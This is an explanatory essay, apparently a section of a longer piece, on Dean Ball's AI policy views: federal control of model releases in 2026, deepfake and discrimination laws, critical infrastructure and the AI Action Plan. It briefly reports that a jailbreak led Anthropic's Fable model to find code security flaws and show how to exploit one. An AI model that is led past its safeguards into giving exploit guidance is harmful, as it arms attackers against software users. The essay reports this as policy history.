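By then, without any licensing statute, the federal government had begun deciding which models the public could use. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary testing programme for frontier models. According to NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), the order expressly denied authorising "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Ball argued that it had still created compulsory licensing.

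Events soon supported Ball's view. Days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department forced it off the market with an export-control order. The law firm Steptoe explained that the order was based on a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The jailbreak had led Fable to identify security flaws in code and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Ball called the government's move "simply cartoonish." Officials then asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies.

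Ball set out his remedies on 26 June in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. Eight days earlier, Axios had reported his new job in *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). Ball disclosed the job in his essay and said the proposals were his own. OpenAI stood to gain from freer releases and protection against lawsuits, but Ball had published the core of the plan 14 months earlier.

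He complained that nobody, including the government, knew what a developer had to do to get permission. The federal centre for testing AI models had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis. Delay was expensive because developers recover much of a model's cost in the first few months after release. It also kept them from learning how their safeguards worked in ordinary use. He thought power would become dangerously concentrated if only the government and a few large companies could use the best models.

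Ball wanted Congress to turn the state transparency laws into federal law. He also wanted private auditors to check whether the largest developers were following their own published safety frameworks, and to monitor those developers' internal use of AI to build more powerful AI. Government would license the auditors and could reward certified companies with protection from lawsuits or with public contracts, or even make certification a condition of working in the field. Ball mentioned this last option, which comes close to licensing companies, without insisting on it.

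He accepted that checking a company against its own rules is a limited test, but argued that nobody yet knew how to write excellent safety standards and that the developers were best placed to start. He described a bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act, as very close to his plan.

In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who had defended SB 1047, agreed with most of Ball's diagnosis. He thought the remedies were a reasonable start but "the least you can do", and that some limits on access to the very best models were inevitable. He also expected the government to release the models after some delay, whereas Ball had predicted that it would keep refusing until it had a safety standard.

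Mowshowitz was right about the release. The government lifted its restrictions on Fable on 30 June, and the model returned worldwide the next day, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Steptoe reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for its own security flaws, report malicious use and coordinate future launches with the government. By 12 July OpenAI was offering GPT-5.6 Sol on ordinary paid plans, as a post quoted by Willison (2026) shows. But the conditions on Anthropic supported Ball's broader point, and even after Fable's return, Fortune (2026) described American policy as "essentially a licensing regime".

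Ball's old worry about political pressure on regulators also became more justified that week, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss the leaders of regulatory agencies at will, except at the Federal Reserve. Ball offered private certification as a partial solution, in which politicians would decide how safe AI must be and technical bodies would decide how to measure its safety. But the president could probably dismiss the commissioners who license those bodies, so the ruling would weaken Ball's system too.

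In August 2024, Ball asked for known facts before regulation. By his own account, those facts were available by June 2026. He called the government's security concerns serious and regretted not having argued harder, while at the White House, against officials who dismissed those concerns.

The best argument against Ball's 2024 position is that waiting for the facts left the government unprepared when they came. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* blamed the government's improvised response on legislators who had failed to act in time. Ball told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he had long feared we would "lock ourselves in to some suboptimal dynamic", and a law written before reasoning models existed could have done that. But the amended SB 1047 already contained the main element of his 2026 plan, a published safety plan checked by an outside auditor. SB 53 already required the published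 plans when Fable appeared, but no law in force required the audits.

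## Regulating conduct and building government capacity

In October 2024 Mercatus published two policy briefs, both titled *Shaping the AI Revolution*, which described what Ball and Mittelsteadt wanted in place of licensing and compute thresholds. Ball (2024) wrote for state and local leaders, and Mittelsteadt (2024) for federal ones. They worked together on both briefs, which open with the same four principles.

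Governments should build "state agility", the ability to respond to problems that nobody predicted. This requires agencies to have enough money and staff, and not too many confusing rules. Officials should look for an engineering fix before regulating, and any regulator should have the technical tools to enforce its rules. Policy should encourage *diffusion*, the spread of a technology from invention into ordinary use. The law should target harmful conduct rather than AI models.

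Ball compared AI with electricity. He wrote that American government helped electrification mostly by investing in power generation and infrastructure, not by regulating light bulbs. He gave another reason for the permissionless default: people discover a technology's dangers by using it widely.

### Deepfakes and punishment after the fact

*Conduct-based regulation* prohibits a harmful act, such as fraud, whatever tool the offender uses. Such laws go out of date slowly, even though the methods for building AI change within months. Fraud, for example, has been a crime for centuries.

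In early 2024 a finance worker in Hong Kong transferred $25 million to criminals who had used AI to impersonate the company's chief financial officer on a video call. This was fraud, just as it would have been if they had used a forged letter. Prosecuting it as fraud wouldn't require showing which model the criminals used, and it wouldn't impose new duties on the model's developer.

Ball (2024), in *The Deepfake Challenge*, a Mercatus study for state legislators, found that existing law was often enough to deal with deepfakes. For example, prosecutors had charged a political consultant who cloned President Biden's voice for calls urging people in New Hampshire not to vote. But Ball also found gaps in state law. Some states protect only celebrities and other public figures from misuse of their likeness, some don't protect a person's voice, and many allow a lawsuit only if the misuse was commercial.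 As a result, someone who clones a neighbour's voice only to humiliate them may not have broken any law.

State legislators had introduced more than 300 deepfake bills that year, and many of those that passed protected only politicians or covered only sexual images. Ball wanted to protect everyone against people who distribute a digital replica with malicious intent. Making a replica would remain legal. Websites would be immune from lawsuits if they removed the material within a set time after a request. Ball suggested ten business days.

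Ball opposed laws that try to prevent deepfakes altogether. His example was AB 3211, a failed California bill that would have required AI companies to put hard-to-remove watermarks on everything their models produced. A text watermark nudges the model towards certain words, in a pattern that software can detect. Rewording the text can destroy the pattern, a social media post is usually too short to show it, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can delete the code that adds it. For images, the main alternative is a label stored in the file, but taking a screenshot removes it, and a skilled forger can attach an authentic-looking label to a fake. Ball thought such tools were useful only in narrow settings, such as checking documents that people submit to a court under penalty of perjury.

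His technical objections are strong, but punishment and removal can also come too late for deepfakes. Shortly before a close election in Slovakia in 2023, a fake recording of a candidate planning to rig the vote spread widely. News outlets quickly identified it as fake, but Slovak law barred them from covering politics in the 48 hours before the vote. A ten-day deadline would have expired after the election, though nobody can show that the recording decided the result.

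### Harm that punishment can't repair

If someone uses a model to make a pathogen that kills thousands of people, murder law applies but achieves very little. The attacker may be willing to die or be impossible to identify, and no sentence or payment would repair the damage. Laws against conspiracy and possessing dangerous pathogens also regulate conduct and apply earlier, but only if the police learn of the plan in time.

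In both the deepfake study and the dispute over SB 1047, Ball wanted evidence before costly rules. Nobody had yet seen a model that could design a biological weapon or carry out a devastating cyberattack on its own. This argument soon became outdated for cyberattacks, and by June 2026 Ball said that models with frightening hacking abilities had arrived about when he expected.

The briefs also recommended, in a single sentence, that policymakers invest in making society "less vulnerable to potential threats." This has an important advantage over regulating developers, because a well-defended pipeline is harder to attack whether the attacker uses an American model, a Chinese one or none at all, and the defence still works after someone publishes a dangerous model's parameters.

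Mittelsteadt made specific proposals for defending computer systems, but none of the 23 options in the two briefs concerns biological weapons, where the equivalent defences would include faster vaccine production and better disease surveillance. Defences take years to build, while a company can release a model in a day. Holding back a dangerous model for a few months would give the people who run water plants and power grids time to prepare, so building defences, the briefs' best answer to catastrophic risk, is also a reason for some control over releases.

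### Bills on hiring, lending and housing

*Use-based regulation* applies to AI in particular settings, such as hiring or lending. In February 2025, while Ball was still at Mercatus, he listed 12 states that were considering such laws, most of which were intended to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". Colorado had already passed one. Ball (2025) showed in *The EU AI Act is Coming to America* that these laws closely resembled the European Union's AI Act. For instance, Virginia's bill exempted systems that performed "a narrow procedural task", the exact words of the European law. Many of the sponsors belonged to a working group convened by the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that denied any part in coordinating the bills.

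Ball had called the Texas bill HB 1709 the most aggressive AI regulation with a serious chance of becoming law in America. It applied mainly to AI that was a "substantial factor" in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and medical care. In Hyperdimensional that January, he described what it would mean for a company hiring someone. The company might use AI to draft the job description, place advertisements, block bots, filter applications, extract information from CVs, schedule interviews and set the salary.

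By Ball's count, the company would need a separate impact assessment for each of these seven uses. It would have to rewrite each one every year, and again whenever a developer substantially modified the system. It would also need a risk management policy and, as Fortune (2025) reported, would have to tell consumers when they were interacting with a high-risk AI system. Only small businesses were exempt. Most violations carried fines of $50,000 to $100,000, and Ball put the company's possible total at $350,000 to $1.4 million. The higher figure assumes two violations for each system.

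He probably overstated how much the bill covered. A "substantial factor" had to weigh more than anything else in the decision. A program that rejects 900 of 1,000 applicants meets that test, but one that schedules interviews almost certainly doesn't. A cautious company might write the assessments anyway, because a wrong guess would be expensive.

For the overall cost, Ball borrowed an estimate that the EU law would usually add 5 to 15 percent to a company's spending on AI, and at most 17 percent. A company that spends $1 million a year on AI would pay an extra $50,000 to $170,000. The estimate was for a different law and predated ChatGPT. Ball expected general-purpose models to raise the cost because they have so many uses, but he had no measurement of the increase.

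Supporters wanted to stop discrimination before anyone lost out on a job or a home because of it. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), a statement from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, describes Colorado's law as covering access to jobs, health care, education, housing and "other life necessities". The case for checking in advance is that rejected applicants rarely learn how software ranked them, so they can't easily sue.

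Ball replied that discrimination was already illegal and that there was too little evidence of harm to justify the cost. He cited a Washington Post survey that had found only eight false arrests caused by facial recognition. That count includes only the errors that were discovered. His other example gives more support to his opponents. Hospitals had used a system trained on past spending, and because they had spent less on Black patients, it recommended less care for them. This could happen without anyone intending it, and patients could be harmed before anyone noticed. A required comparison of the system's recommendations by race might have caught the problem at far less cost than assessing every use of AI.

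Neither state kept its original plan. Governor Greg Abbott signed a reduced version of the Texas bill in June 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Parker, Hockaday and Lewis, 2025, *Pared Back Version of Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*). The final law prohibits AI *intended* for discrimination, and only the attorney general can enforce it, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). This is close to conduct-based regulation, and it would probably not cover the hospital system. HB 1709 would also have created an AI council with the power to write binding rules. The final law's council only provides guidance and reviews ethical and legal issues, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

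Colorado's law never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it in 2024 despite reservations, and a task force then failed to agree on what "substantial factor" should mean. Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new law drops the duty of care and annual impact assessments but still requires companies to keep records and disclose their use of AI. The new law applies from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

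The retreat shows that Ball's complaints persuaded legislators, or at least matched their own. No company ever had to comply with the original law, so the retreat doesn't show who was right about its costs and benefits. The argument continues over the rules for the new law. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that Colorado still hadn't published a quantitative estimate of compliance costs, while EPIC asked for stronger rules.

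### State laws or a national one

Under *federal preemption*, a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2024 Ball thought a federal law would be the best way to deal with deepfakes, but he expected the states to act first. In February 2025 he warned that every new state law on algorithmic discrimination would make preemption harder, because members of Congress don't like to take power from the states they represent. That April, Mercatus published his one-page *State AI Policy Principles* (2025), which repeated the four principles for state legislators.

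By June 2026 Ball was more hopeful about the states. He praised them as laboratories for policy in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, an interview he gave after accepting the OpenAI job but before starting it. California, New York and Illinois had adopted similar transparency rules for frontier developers, and he wanted Congress to make rules of that kind national. He still disliked some state laws, such as Illinois's ban on AI mental-health services. A national transparency law would not resolve disputes over laws like that ban, because the states disagree about which uses of AI to allow as well as what developers should publish.

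### Making agencies more capable

Conduct-based regulation depends on agencies that can investigate and enforce the law. Mittelsteadt therefore wanted every federal agency to review its statutes and explain how they applied to AI. The Federal Communications Commission had done this for robocalls, ruling that an existing law covered AI-generated voices. The Office of Management and Budget or another agency would then combine the results into a map of who regulates which uses of AI. Congress could use the map to find gaps and contradictions, and a small company without lawyers could look up which rules applied to it.

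The government had tried something similar in a 2020 executive order, which directed agencies to identify their powers over AI and write plans. Only 12 percent complied, according to a Stanford white paper that Mittelsteadt cited. He blamed the timing, since President Trump signed the order weeks before leaving office, and the lack of anyone in charge. He wanted the budget office to coordinate a second attempt, and Congress to require it by law if that failed too. The low compliance rate supports his claim that agencies lack capacity, but it also casts doubt on his programme, since those agencies would have to carry it out.

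Mittelsteadt's proposals on cybersecurity were more concrete. The National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of known software flaws that engineers check every day, had a backlog because its staff was too small for the number of new flaws. He wanted Congress to fund more staff. He also wanted the government to find out which free software components are most widely used, because a flaw in one of them can affect many systems. One such flaw, Log4Shell, affected 94 percent of cloud environments. These measures help against attackers with or without AI, although a database can only warn a water company about a flaw, and someone still has to install the fix.

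Mittelsteadt also proposed federal research grants and prizes for forensic tools to help investigators determine whether a recording is genuine, who made it and, if a criminal has adapted an existing model, which one. Without such tools, a law against malicious deepfakes may be impossible to enforce. Ball admitted that the detection systems of 2024 were "quite poor".

Ball recommended that each state agency have a chief AI officer whose main job would be to promote AI. He didn't want these officers to become internal regulators, because he thought agencies already resisted new technology enough. They would start with backlogs and staff shortages, and with internal tasks where a mistake would do less damage. One use he suggested was maintaining the old software that had broken down under the demand for welfare benefits during the pandemic. This order is sensible, but an official whose job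 is to spread AI has little reason to report that it isn't working. Ball proposed public reports on the benefits of AI but didn't ask for them to cover its failures.

### What counts as critical infrastructure

Protecting critical infrastructure first is popular with both parties, but Mittelsteadt found that American law barely limits what the term means. In *Critical Risks*, which the Mercatus Center published in March 2024, he added up government figures for three of the 16 official sectors: chemicals (25 percent of the economy), commercial facilities (20 percent) and healthcare (17.4 percent). They total more than half the economy, though the exact share is uncertain because the figures may overlap. The official categories include casinos, perfume makers and car paint, and Mittelsteadt was right that a law written for power grids could cover much of the economy.

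The categories are broad because the government designed them after the attacks of 11 September 2001 for sharing information about threats, where including too many companies makes sense. Their breadth becomes a problem when Congress imposes duties on the companies they cover. On Mittelsteadt's reading, a 2023 Senate bill that most people saw as narrow would have regulated driverless taxis because ride-sharing belongs to the transport sector.

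Mittelsteadt wanted Congress to replace the broad categories, for regulatory purposes, with a short list of systems the country can't do without. A congressional commission had proposed such a list in 2020, and the RAND Corporation had since developed formulas for choosing the systems. He insisted that Congress write the limits into law, because an agency with discretion would gradually extend them. This conflicts with the briefs' preference for flexible rules. A fixed list protects businesses from an expanding regulator, but the government may need months or years to add a system that unexpectedly becomes essential.

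### The Action Plan as a test

Ball was able to apply these ideas at the White House, where he drafted much of the July 2025 AI Action Plan. In the June 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he estimated that the government had completed 30 to 40 percent of the plan in 11 months, which he called "pretty good". Some of the work is classified, so nobody outside the government can check the figure.

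The briefs' emphasis on diffusion became central to the plan, which promoted the use of AI in the United States and the export of American AI. Ball thought adoption at home was going well, especially in the military. He had wanted detailed studies of what stops hospitals and the veterans' health system from using AI, but ran out of time.

*Building America's Applied AI Workforce*, a Mercatus brief by Ball (2024), argued that AI would not spread well enough without specially trained workers. The public took up coding agents, AI systems that write software with little supervision, faster than Ball had expected, which is some evidence against his argument. But he had been thinking partly of factories, where adoption may still need these workers.

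The briefs had praised government investment in electric power, and the plan addressed power supplies too. Ball expected federal regulators to announce faster grid connections for large electricity users within days. But he said the government's export controls on frontier models came with about 90 minutes' notice and confirmed foreign fears that Americans would switch off their models in a dispute.

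The plan contained little on how to govern dangerous models. Ball said the subject was politically difficult inside the administration. He also thought most of the answers required legislation, and the plan covered only what the executive branch could do alone. In hindsight, he would have added advice on how not to panic.

He did include measures to build technical expertise in government and have outsiders evaluate models. By 2026, he said, senior officials were reinventing these ideas. He guessed that about 20 people were improvising the country's AI rules and that 15 of them had little background in AI. The government had shown it could act fast, which was part of what the briefs meant by agility, but it had too few people who understood AI.

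The federal testing centre should have supplied some of that expertise. Mittelsteadt had asked Congress in his brief to let the centre, then called the AI Safety Institute, study new problems so that policy would rest on facts. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a division of the Commerce Department. When the June 2026 order created a separate testing programme, Ball objected that intelligence agencies would mostly run it and that its details would be secret. He thought a country makes better decisions when many people can examine the evidence.

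The centre has since lost some of its independence. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre's staff were informally answering to a White House office, in a story PBS News carried as *AP sources* (2026). The same story, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), describes the centre as a tiny division that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Closer ties to the White House might give the testers more influence over decisions. But if they publish nothing, outsiders can't tell whether the government is restricting a model because of what the tests found.
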